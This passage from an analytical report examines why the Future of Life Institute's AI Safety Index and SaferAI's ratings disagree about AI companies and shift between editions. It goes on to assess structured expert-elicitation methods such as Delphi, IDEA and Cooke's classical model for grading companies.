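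If this explains the whole difference, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in the AI Safety Index should mostly disappear in the domain that grades only their frameworks. The full December 2025 report includes the numerical domain scores, which the web page and two-page summary leave out. Each domain had to have at least three reviewers.

| Edition | Google DeepMind's overall lead over Meta | Its lead in Safety Frameworks |
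|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 0.70 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| July 2026 | 0.69 | Less than 0.6 (C against C-) |

The July 2025 result fits SaferAI's explanation but isn't independent evidence for it, because the domain "imports" SaferAI's assessment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). One of the sheets, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), is a table of weighted criteria in SaferAI's format, in which Meta scores 33% and Google DeepMind 17%. Reviewers who saw those scores may have graded Meta higher as a result.

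For December, the institute kept SaferAI's indicators but had its own panel do all the scoring. Google DeepMind then took a large lead, nearly as large as its overall lead. The change in method may not be the reason, because the company had also expanded its framework and the panel had new members. But the December scores show that differences in the subjects the scorecards cover can't explain the whole disagreement.

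Mistakes could explain why SaferAI ranks Meta higher, since Meta leads by only one point and gains about 1.5 points from its higher score for risk tolerance alone. But correcting a small mistake would leave the two companies nearly level, while the December panel put them 0.83 points apart.

The reviewers and SaferAI seem to have noticed many of the same things. The December report and Stelling and colleagues both praise Meta's risk modelling and the wider range of risks in Google DeepMind's framework. The two groups differ on how much credit these strengths deserve. On the panel's scale, Google DeepMind is about 90% of the way from Meta's score to OpenAI's. No reweighting of SaferAI's four dimensions can reproduce this. The weighting that helps Google DeepMind most, which counts only risk treatment, puts it only about 40% of the way.

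The reviewers must therefore have weighted the criteria differently, read Google DeepMind's framework more generously, or let the company's other safety work influence the grade. Separate grades for each criterion would help show which of these happened.

### When rankings match

Both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. It is tempting to treat this as confirmation, but the scorecards borrow from one another:

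- The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, SaferAI also shared its evidence.
- The index uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in the Existential Safety domain.
- SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for its finding that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

If SaferAI's researchers overlook a useful passage in OpenAI's framework and give OpenAI a lower score as a result, reviewers who rely on the same evidence may also score it lower. The two results would then match because of the mistake.

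A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Let *T* be the variance in scores due to real differences between companies, *S* the variance due to errors that two scorecards share, and *E* the variance due to each scorecard's separate errors. If these are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$\frac{T + S}{T + S + E}$$

If *T* is 1 and each scorecard has separate errors with a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. If half of that error variance is shared, the correlation rises to 0.75, although neither scorecard has become more accurate.

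In December 2025, the overlap was fairly limited. Safety Frameworks, which uses SaferAI's indicators, is one of the index's six domains, and AI Lab Watch's list feeds one of the four indicators in another. If the indicators are weighted equally, about a fifth of the index depends on material from the other two scorecards. Averaging only the five domains other than Safety Frameworks keeps the five companies in the same order, so the correlation with SaferAI's ranking is still 0.7, and the shared indicators can't explain the match.

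Even scorecards that share no staff, indicators or grading sheets would rely mostly on what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best scores for information sharing in the December index, and wrote the frameworks that SaferAI rated highest. They may well be the most careful companies, but their high marks on both scorecards could also reflect good documentation. Checking this would take other evidence, such as inspections inside the companies.

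## Why grades changed between editions

Two editions of the same scorecard can also give one company quite different marks. The Future of Life Institute has published these overall scores in the AI Safety Index so far:

| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
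| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI until 2025) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| *Average of these six* | *1.25* | *1.57* | *1.74* | *1.63* |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The six companies graded in every edition scored 0.38 points higher on average in July 2026 than in December 2024. This increase may not mean that they became safer, since the institute writes in the July 2026 report that companies are "moving backward" in several respects.

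Most of the rise came between the first two editions, when the Future of Life Institute rebuilt the index. A little over half of that first rise came from a single domain, called Transparency & Communication in 2024 and Information Sharing in July 2025. Of its five original indicators, only the one on how leaders talk about extreme risks clearly stayed in the domain, and the one on lobbying moved to Governance & Accountability. OpenAI's score in the domain rose from 0.88 to 3.00, which accounts for 0.35 of its overall rise of 0.78. In the July 2025 edition, a reviewer told the institute that OpenAI's focus on safety had decreased over the past year.

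### Seven possible causes

| Cause | What is different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | What the company does | Anthropic began to train on users' conversations by default in August 2025 |
| Disclosure | What the company reveals about existing practices | Google DeepMind described its whistleblowing policy in the survey |
| Indicators | The topics in a domain | Military use was an indicator in 2024, disappeared in 2025 and came back in 2026 |
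| Evidence supplied | What staff tell reviewers about the same topics | Staff wrote a fuller explanation of Chinese regulation |
| Panel membership | Who grades | Two reviewers joined in December 2025 |
| Standards | What the same reviewer expects | A reviewer stops giving credit for something that most companies now do |
| Chance | Nothing in particular | A reviewer torn between a C and a C+ picks the other one this time |

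A company has become more or less careful only if its conduct has changed. Better disclosure is useful, but a company that publishes an old policy hasn't changed how it treats its employees.

Chance alone could produce fairly large changes. In the earlier illustration with seven reviewers, an overall score had a standard error of about 0.15 even if no reviewer was generally strict or lenient. The difference between two such scores from separate panels has a standard error of about 0.22, so a change would have to exceed roughly 0.43 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Between the last two editions, only the falls of xAI and DeepSeek were that large. Returning reviewers should lower this threshold, because their opinions partly carry over, but having fewer than seven graders in a domain raises it. In either case, OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is far too small to distinguish from chance.

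### Anthropic's governance grade

Anthropic's grade for Governance & Accountability fell from an A- (3.70) in July 2025 to a B- (2.82) in December. But in the December report, the Future of Life Institute lists improved governance among Anthropic's achievements, because the company had shared more about its whistleblowing policy.

The likeliest explanation is that the institute moved lobbying to Information Sharing. (This reversed the institute's earlier move, since lobbying had started out in the same domain in 2024.) The July 2025 panel had treated lobbying as a significant factor in governance. It credited Anthropic and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, for supporting AI regulation, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing it. Removing lobbying should therefore have lowered the first two companies' grades and raised the other three:

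| Company | Reviewers' view of its lobbying | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favourable | 3.70 | 2.82 | −0.88 |
| xAI | Favourable | 1.85 | 1.20 | −0.65 |
| OpenAI | Unfavourable | 1.70 | 2.54 | +0.84 |
| Google DeepMind | Unfavourable | 1.00 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| Meta | Unfavourable | 0.85 | 1.28 | +0.43 |
| Z.ai | Not mentioned | 1.35 | 1.08 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek | Not mentioned | 1.35 | 1.14 | −0.21 |

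All five moved in the expected direction. But the size of Anthropic's fall is hard to explain this way. Suppose lobbying made up a share *w* of the July grade, Anthropic deserved an A+ for it, and the rest of its record was worth 2.82 both times. Then

$$4.3w + 2.82(1-w) = 3.70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.59$$

Lobbying was one of five indicators. If all five had counted equally, at 20% each, moving it would have lowered Anthropic's grade by only 0.30 points, a third of the actual fall. For the move to explain the whole fall, reviewers would have had to give lobbying about three times that weight.

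The graders also changed. The July governance scores look like the averages of two reviewers' scores. In the full December report, all eight governance scores are multiples of 0.02, which is what averaging five reviewers' scores would produce. If both inferences are right, at least three of the five hadn't graded governance in July, although the institute describes the panel as largely the same.

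A score as high as 3.70 from two people was probably also partly luck, and a larger group would tend to give a lower one. The same effect would raise very low scores, which fits Meta and Google DeepMind. It doesn't explain why OpenAI gained 0.84, because OpenAI started at the average for the seven companies. OpenAI had another reason to rise. It had restructured as a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider its mission as well as profit, and one reviewer thought the result was "far better than expected".

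The lobbying indicator probably explains part of Anthropic's drop in grade, and the new graders could explain the rest. There is very little reason to think Anthropic's governance got worse.

### Z.ai and DeepSeek

Between July and December 2025, Z.ai's overall score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65. The other five companies gained 0.11 on average. In the December edition, the institute also gave reviewers a structured explanation of Chinese regulation for the first time, because it thought the index had been too Western-centric.

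The explanation clearly had some effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers praised China's labelling rules and gave weight to its mandatory incident reporting. DeepSeek's score for Information Sharing rose from 0 to 1.74, which added 0.29 to its overall score.

But several other things changed in the same edition, including the panel, which Yi Zeng joined as its first member based in China. Reviewers had also already received some notes on Chinese law in the July grading sheets. In the sheet on dangerous-capability tests, for example, the Future of Life Institute explained that public AI services in China must pass a security assessment supervised by the government.

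DeepSeek's score for Current Harms nearly doubled, from 0.85 to 1.67, although the institute assessed the same model, R1, both times. The other six companies' scores fell or stayed level. In July, reviewers had singled out DeepSeek for failing adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For the December edition, the institute dropped both of its outside tests of this kind, one from a contest run with the UK AI Security Institute and one from Cisco, because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a broader set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Dropping the tests DeepSeek did worst on probably helped it at least as much as the credit for Chinese labelling rules.

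In July 2026, Z.ai's grade fell by 0.24 and DeepSeek's by 0.55. The institute kept the regulatory explanation and Zeng stayed on the panel, so the grades can't have fallen because either was removed.

Z.ai's change in grade has a fairly good explanation. In December, reviewers praised its external testing, particularly its willingness to let testers publish whatever they found. In 2026, the company admitted that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Its Risk Assessment score fell from 1.50 to an F (below 0.70), which alone lowered its overall score by at least 0.13.

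DeepSeek's fall is much harder to explain:

| Domain | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 0 | 1.00 | F |
| Current Harms | 0.85 | 1.67 | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 0.55 | F |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 0 | F |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.35 | 1.14 | F |
| Information Sharing | 0 | 1.74 | D- |

The institute reports weak benchmark results for DeepSeek in 2026, and the new indicator on military use includes American allegations that DeepSeek has supported China's army. Both could have lowered DeepSeek's grade for Current Harms. But DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F for governance, where the reported findings are mostly about a lack of evidence, as they were in December. It got a D for risk assessment in December, even though the institute was still advising it to publish basic model evaluations. The December panel was probably more generous than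 the panels before and after it to companies with little evidence to grade.

### xAI's fall

xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65 in July 2026, after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and to "undress" people in photographs. The institute had just added an indicator for major safety incidents to Current Harms. It is tempting to connect these facts, and the connection is mostly wrong.

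xAI already had an F for Current Harms in December, with a score of 0.57. Even if every reviewer gave it an F in 2026, the domain could have lowered its overall score by only 0.57 / 6, or about 0.1. The letters that the Future of Life Institute published for the other domains show roughly where the rest of the fall came from:

| Domain | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
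| Risk Assessment | 1.18 | D- | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Current Harms | 0.57 | F | −0.10 to +0.02 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | D | −0.08 to −0.03 |
| Existential Safety | 0.40 | F | −0.07 to +0.05 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.20 | F | −0.20 to −0.08 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | D | −0.20 to −0.15 |
| Total | | | −0.52 |

Information Sharing and governance together account for between 0.23 and 0.40 of the 0.52 points. xAI's failure to answer the 2026 survey could have affected both. Answering the survey is itself an indicator in Information Sharing. In governance, the December findings included details from xAI's survey response about how it investigates complaints and protects employees who make them. If reviewers no longer had those details, xAI's grade could have fallen without any change in its practices.

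The survey probably explains only part of xAI's drop. With equal weights, the survey indicator is worth only about 0.4 points in Information Sharing, where xAI lost at least 0.9. Reviewers also found little evidence of a meaningful safety team and criticised the gap between Musk's public warnings and the company's near silence on policy. The incidents may also have made reviewers less willing to trust xAI in other domains, but only their individual grades and comments could show whether they did.

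### Meta's rise

Meta gained 0.22 points in the same edition and moved up to fourth place. The first achievement the institute lists for Meta is a safety framework with more detail on how the company identifies risks and how they could lead to harm.

Meta's score for Safety Frameworks rose from 1.62 to a C- (at least 1.70 but below 2.00). This added between 0.01 and 0.06 to its overall score, so most of Meta's rise came from elsewhere. Information Sharing added more, between 0.08 and 0.14. Meta answered the survey for the first time in 2026, and reviewers noticed a more serious attitude to AI risk after a change of leadership. They also credited it with more testing, which raised its grade for Risk Assessment from a D to a D+.

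Meta's grade for Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D-, which limited its overall gain. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The fall appears to result from the new incidents indicator. The seven earlier indicators covered benchmarks, fine-tuning, watermarking and privacy, so harm to children on Meta's platforms would have had no obvious place among them.

It is plausible that Meta really improved, because the reported changes cover testing, its framework and its leaders' attitudes. The size of the improvement is uncertain. Its rise is well within what chance could produce, and some of the gain came from telling the institute about practices that may have been in place for years. (The institute has also counted Meta's framework as progress twice. It listed the publication of the framework as an achievement in December 2025, although the panel had already graded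 a Meta framework that July.)

### Are the indicators stable enough?

In its July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute argues that because it keeps the indicators "largely stable", its index "tracks how each company's practices evolve over time".

The claim about stability is fair for the latest edition, which kept all 35 indicators from December and added two. It is less accurate for the December edition, which kept 31 of the 33 indicators from July 2025 but moved one of them, lobbying, into Information Sharing. Four of the ten indicators in that domain hadn't been there six months earlier. The claim doesn't hold for the first edition, whose 42 indicators included carbon offsets, boards of directors and terms of service. None of these has its own indicator now.

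Even perfectly stable indicators wouldn't be enough. Risk Assessment has had the same six since July 2025, apart from a small change of wording, so it is a good test:

| Company | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.50 | 3.18 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.20 | 3.00 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.80 | 2.68 | C+ |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.18 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.35 | 1.50 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 1.18 | D- |
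| DeepSeek | 0 | 1.00 | F |

All seven companies' scores in this domain rose in December, by an average of 0.84 points, after only four and a half months of new evidence. The domain accounted for more than half of the average rise in their overall scores. In July 2026, five of the seven got a lower letter grade than in December, and only Meta got a higher one.

Companies published more about their testing in late 2025, especially xAI. But Anthropic also gained 0.68 points in the edition in which it stopped running human uplift trials, which test whether a model makes people better at causing harm. The July panel had praised Anthropic as the only company to run one. Reviewers could reasonably have thought that improvements in its other tests outweighed this loss. Still, when every company's grade rises and most then fall again, a change in who graded the domain or how strictly they graded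 it is at least as likely an explanation as an improvement across the whole industry.

Safety Frameworks has the opposite problem, because a grade did not fall when reviewers thought a company had got worse. The four indicators were the same in December 2025 and July 2026. Between those editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer wrote that this had weakened frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's framework grade still rose from a C+ to a B-. The rise may have been tiny, since its December score of 2.65 was already close to a B-, and the panel may have liked the new version's provisions for outside review. But someone who used the grade to track Anthropic's commitments would have missed a change that the institute presents as one of the main events of the year.

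### SaferAI's change of scope

SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell between October 2024 and July 2025, but SaferAI had also narrowed its evidence from all public documents to safety frameworks.

If the criteria and the scorers' standards stay the same, reading fewer documents can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. Companies that describe good practices in research papers and model cards but leave them out of their frameworks could lose the most. Google DeepMind is a likely example, since it publishes a lot of safety research but its framework contains few firm commitments. The two companies' scores could therefore have fallen even if neither had weakened anything. Both revised their frameworks during this period, though, so they may also have weakened something. SaferAI's criteria and scale changed too.

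SaferAI could measure how much its new rules changed the grades by applying them to the frameworks that companies had in October 2024. Suppose a company scored 40% in 2024 on all its documents and 31% in 2025 on its framework alone. If its 2024 framework scores 28% under the new rules, the company improved by 3 points and the change of scope lowered its score by 12. Statistical offices often make a similar comparison when they change how they measure prices, using both methods for a while. Regrading would be fairly easy for SaferAI because it grades published texts against written criteria, and the old frameworks are still available.

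### How to separate the causes

It is harder for the AI Safety Index, where the standard is mostly in the reviewers' heads. A simple model is useful here. Let the grade that reviewer *r* gives company *c* in edition *t* be

$$g_{rct} = q_{ct} + s_{rt} + e_{rct}$$

where $q_{ct}$ is what the evidence on the company deserves by some fixed standard, $s_{rt}$ is how lenient the reviewer is in that edition, and $e_{rct}$ is everything else, including chance. A published change mixes all three. Each of the following designs holds something fixed so that the other parts become visible.

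The institute could have the current panel regrade the evidence in an old grading sheet, since the sheets are already in the reports' appendices. If the new panel gives the same sheet a higher grade than the old panel did, the company can't be the reason. The main difficulty is hindsight, since a reviewer who knows that Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause may judge its 2025 framework more harshly than anyone did in 2025.

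Six of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had also served in December 2025, and five of the six domains had identical indicators in both editions. The institute could therefore use the grades it already has to recalculate the change in those five domains, including only reviewers who graded the same domain both times, and publish only the averages. This would remove the effects of new reviewers and new indicators, but returning reviewers may still have become stricter.

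Staff could write grading sheets for two invented companies, one fairly good and one poor, and include them unchanged in every edition. Because the evidence on these companies would stay the same, any change in their grades must come from the panel. Survey researchers use short fictional cases called anchoring vignettes in much the same way. Two companies are better than one because a panel can become stricter about weak companies without changing its view of strong ones. The drawbacks are that volunteers who already grade up to nine companies would have to grade two more, and those who return would eventually recognise the invented ones.

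Here is an invented example of what regrading could reveal. A company's score in one domain rises from 2.0 to 2.4, so its letter goes from a C to a C+. The new panel grades four versions of the evidence:

| Panel | Evidence | Score | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old sheet | 2.0 | | |
| New | Old sheet | 2.3 | +0.3 | Panel, standards and chance |
| New | Old sheet, plus facts that were true then but came out later | 2.6 | +0.3 | Disclosure |
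| New | New sheet, old indicators only | 2.5 | −0.1 | Conduct |
| New | New sheet, all indicators | 2.4 | −0.1 | Indicators |

The published score rose by 0.4 points, even though the company's conduct got slightly worse. The score rose because the panel graded more generously and the company disclosed good practices it already had.

The other two designs can check the first step. If a fixed reference company's grade also rose by 0.3, the new panel is probably more lenient in general, not just toward this company. If the reviewers who served on both panels gave the old sheet the same grades as before, the 0.3 rise came from the new members.

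The exact split can depend on the order of the steps, because causes interact. For example, a new indicator on incidents matters more for a company that has just had an incident. Doing this for every company and domain would be too much work, so the best place to start would be Risk Assessment, whose indicators have hardly changed since July 2025. If the current panel graded the sheets from July and December 2025 without knowing the original scores, the institute would learn whether the evidence had improved by 0.84 points in four and a half months.

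## Structured elicitation as an alternative to free grading

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade once, and the institute averages their grades. If a reviewer misreads a grading sheet or interprets "external review" differently from the others, the resulting grade enters the average uncorrected. Structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing, revising and combining expert judgements, could catch some of these mistakes. Researchers mostly use it to estimate things that nobody has measured, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt.

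Structured elicitation has many versions. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five for healthcare decisions alone. Four are well known outside medicine: Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework and Cooke's classical model.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
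2. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and can keep or change their answers.
4. The organisers repeat this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers meet some rule for consensus.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from September to November 2025. They asked 272 experts how severe 24 AI risks were, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them. Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales, and the researchers declared a consensus on these ratings if at least 90% of experts were within a point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it.

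The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating for an actor's vulnerability was 5, the highest possible, but in only 14% of cases where it was 3. The consensus rule explains part of the difference. A median of 5 means that more than half of the experts chose 5, which is close to the 60% needed for consensus, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if only a fifth chose 3.

The study also shows that repeated rounds can't settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about who is vulnerable, but they call the disagreement about responsibility "largely normative". Reviewers of AI companies face both kinds of question. Whether outsiders tested a model before release is a factual question, but whether a company should fail for skipping this step depends on how much caution the reviewer thinks companies owe the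 public.

Delphi can handle disagreement about values if the organisers stop after a fixed number of rounds and publish any remaining disagreement. If they continue until everyone agrees, the panel may reach agreement only because some members give up.

### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a form of Delphi with two private rounds and a real discussion between them. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

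1. Experts investigate each question on their own and send in a private estimate. Until the discussion, they may talk about the questions with anyone except the other participants.
2. The organisers show the group all the estimates under code names.
3. A facilitator leads a discussion, mainly about why estimates differ and whether everyone understood the question in the same way.
4. The experts make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, usually by averaging.

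For quantities, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth is in between. The organisers then stretch or shrink everyone's ranges to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert thinks outside testers had 10 days with a model, is 60% sure that the true number is between 4 and 19, and the organisers want 80% ranges. The new limits are

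$$10-(10-4)\times\frac{80}{60}=2 \qquad 10+(19-10)\times\frac{80}{60}=22$$

One of the guide's examples shows why the discussion is useful. A group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts put it at 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

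This question came from a larger test. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The researchers could then compare the predictions with the real measurements. Lower numbers are better here:

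| | Median error of individuals | Median error of groups |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Second round | 0.035 | 0.027 |

Averaging within a group reduced the error by about a quarter in the first round, and the second round reduced the groups' error by about another sixth. The AI Safety Index averages its graders' scores, so it already gets the larger benefit. All the groups used the same procedure, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of thinking again.

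In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted participants' accuracy. This is some reason to choose a panel for its variety more than for its members' reputations, although judging a company's safety practices is very different from predicting turtle strandings.

The IDEA guide restricts the procedure to scientific questions, "not value judgments", so a strict reading rules out grading. It is also hard to say what it would mean to be 80% sure that a company deserves between a C- and a B. Others have used IDEA more loosely. For the *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which covers national security, AI and human enhancement, 33 participants used it to score emerging issues, which have no correct scores either. This shows that people can follow the procedure without right answers, but the evidence that it makes judgements more accurate comes from questions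 that had right answers.

Research papers are a closer parallel to grading sheets. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes groups that used IDEA to judge whether published findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. Participants read a document, judged how far to trust it and discussed their reasons, much as a panel of reviewers might. Researchers with experience of IDEA have since proposed, in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, that journals run peer review this way. However, repeating a study can eventually show who was right, and there is no equivalent way to check a safety grade.

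The guide recommends that organisers hold back background information until after the first round, because people tend to anchor on it. The Future of Life Institute could use this recommendation straight away. Reviewers need evidence to grade, but they could do their first grading without the opinions that the institute includes in its grading sheets.

### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework also starts with private judgements and a discussion, but ends with a single answer from the whole group. The facilitator asks the experts to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. The group expresses this as a probability distribution, checks what it implies, and adjusts it until everyone can accept it as a fair description of what they know.

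A protocol that requires experts to agree on an answer is useful for someone who needs one distribution to put into a model, such as a health service deciding whether to pay for a drug. It is poorly suited to a scorecard. Among grant reviewers, discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them. Requiring an agreed answer will probably make this problem worse, and readers couldn't check whether it had, because there would be no private grades from a second round.

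A shared distribution can also make disagreement look like uncertainty. Suppose a panel agrees on a 50% chance that a company deserves a B and a 50% chance that it deserves a D. Every reviewer may be unsure, or half may be certain of a B and the other half certain of a D.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the organisers know them or will soon find out.

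For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. With *N* test questions, the model measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern:

$$2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

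Here $p_i$ is the expected share of answers in each of the four bands and $s_i$ is the actual share. The model converts the result into a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are two invented experts with ten test questions each:

| | Answers in the four bands | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
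| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges were much too narrow, so six of the ten answers fell outside them. The model weights each expert by multiplying statistical accuracy by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. Even if B's ranges were twice as informative as A's, A would get over 200 times B's weight. The model can also give no weight to experts below a minimum accuracy.

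These weights do have an advantage, though it is disputed. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. Randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel did not reproduce the differences between experts, so luck alone doesn't explain why some experts did better.

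Colson and Cooke report that earlier checks were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke makes a good case that the method behind these results makes performance weights look worse than they are. Clemen's method, which Lin and Cheng also used, removes one test question at a time, recalculates the weights and tests them on the missing question. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of heads and another 20%, when the coin has landed on each side equally often. The two deserve equal weight, so their combined prediction is 50%. If you remove one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined prediction of tails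 drops to 32%. The method then tests this prediction against the tail you removed. The same happens in reverse when you remove a head.

Still, Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both of the larger evaluations, which measure its performance with the same combined score that it uses to set the weights. Equal weights had better statistical accuracy on new questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower.

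The 2020 results for best guesses also suggest that most of the improvement came from asking experts how unsure they were, which any panel could do, rather than from weighting them by performance. The usual method of averaging the experts' best guesses gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted method did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights did.

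The classical model can't work for company grades as they stand, because nobody has a set of correct grades to check them against. The Future of Life Institute could write test questions about related facts, such as whether a company will publish safety test results on the day it releases its next model. Reviewers who answer these questions accurately probably understand the companies well. But two reviewers could both predict that xAI would publish nothing and still disagree about whether this deserves a D or an F. If the institute weighted grades by the accuracy of reviewers' predictions, better forecasters would have more influence over the grading standards, even though their accuracy doesn't show that their standards are better.

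### Which protocol survives which objection

| Protocol | Works without right answers? | Resists conformity? | Spares reviewers' time? | Keeps disagreement about values visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | Partly | Only with few rounds | Yes, if it has a fixed number of rounds |
| IDEA | Yes, but nobody can show that it improves accuracy | Partly | Only with few questions | Yes, if the organisers publish individual answers |
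| Sheffield | Yes, with the same problem | No | No, because it needs long meetings | No |
| Cooke | No | Yes, because experts needn't discuss anything | No, because it adds test questions | No, because the weights favour some people's values |

Delphi and IDEA only partly prevent conformity because anonymity hides who holds an opinion but not how many people hold it. A reviewer who learns that six colleagues gave a C may change a B to match without hearing a good argument. Organisers can't prevent this, but they can make it visible by publishing the spread of grades from both rounds and asking reviewers to explain every change.

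Either protocol would suit the AI Safety Index better than the other two, provided the aim is to remove misunderstandings and show what disagreement remains. The aim shouldn't be to get the reviewers to agree.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers

Discussion won't necessarily make a strict reviewer less strict. Two other tools deal with this directly.

Anchoring vignettes, the invented cases that could help compare editions, can also show how reviewers differ. In a 2004 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher, but they also gave higher ratings to invented people with very little influence. After the researchers adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents' ratings were higher.

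The same could happen on a panel. Here are invented grades from two reviewers, each of whom grades two invented companies and one real one:

| | Weak invented company | Strong invented company | Real company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | D (1.0) | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Reviewer 2 | C (2.0) | A (4.0) | C+ (2.3) |

Reviewer 2 gives the real company a higher letter grade than Reviewer 1 does, but rates it lower relative to the two invented companies. Reviewer 1 places it halfway between them, while Reviewer 2 places it only 15% of the way from the weaker to the stronger. Reviewer 2's C+ would be a D+ on Reviewer 1's scale.

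This adjustment works only if reviewers hold real and invented companies to the same standard. They may not, because a reviewer who has followed Meta for years already has opinions about it, but has none about an invented company. The invented weak company also mustn't be too weak. If a strict reviewer gives an F to it and to four real companies, the vignette can't show how the five differ.

Measurement models estimate strictness statistically. V-Dem, the project that measures democracy, assumes that each country has a true level $z_c$ on whatever the experts are rating. Each expert *r* has personal cut-offs $\tau_{r,k}$ between one rating and the next, and a level of consistency $\beta_r$. The probability that the expert gives the country rating *k* is

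$$P(g_{rc}=k)=\Phi(\tau_{r,k}-\beta_r z_c)-\Phi(\tau_{r,k-1}-\beta_r z_c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strict expert has high cut-offs, so a country needs a higher true level to get the same rating. An expert whose ratings are mostly noise has a low $\beta_r$ and so has less influence on the result. Some experts rate several countries, and many also rate vignettes, which lets the model compare experts who mostly know different places. V-Dem publishes each estimate with a range of uncertainty, so readers can see when two countries are too close to separate.

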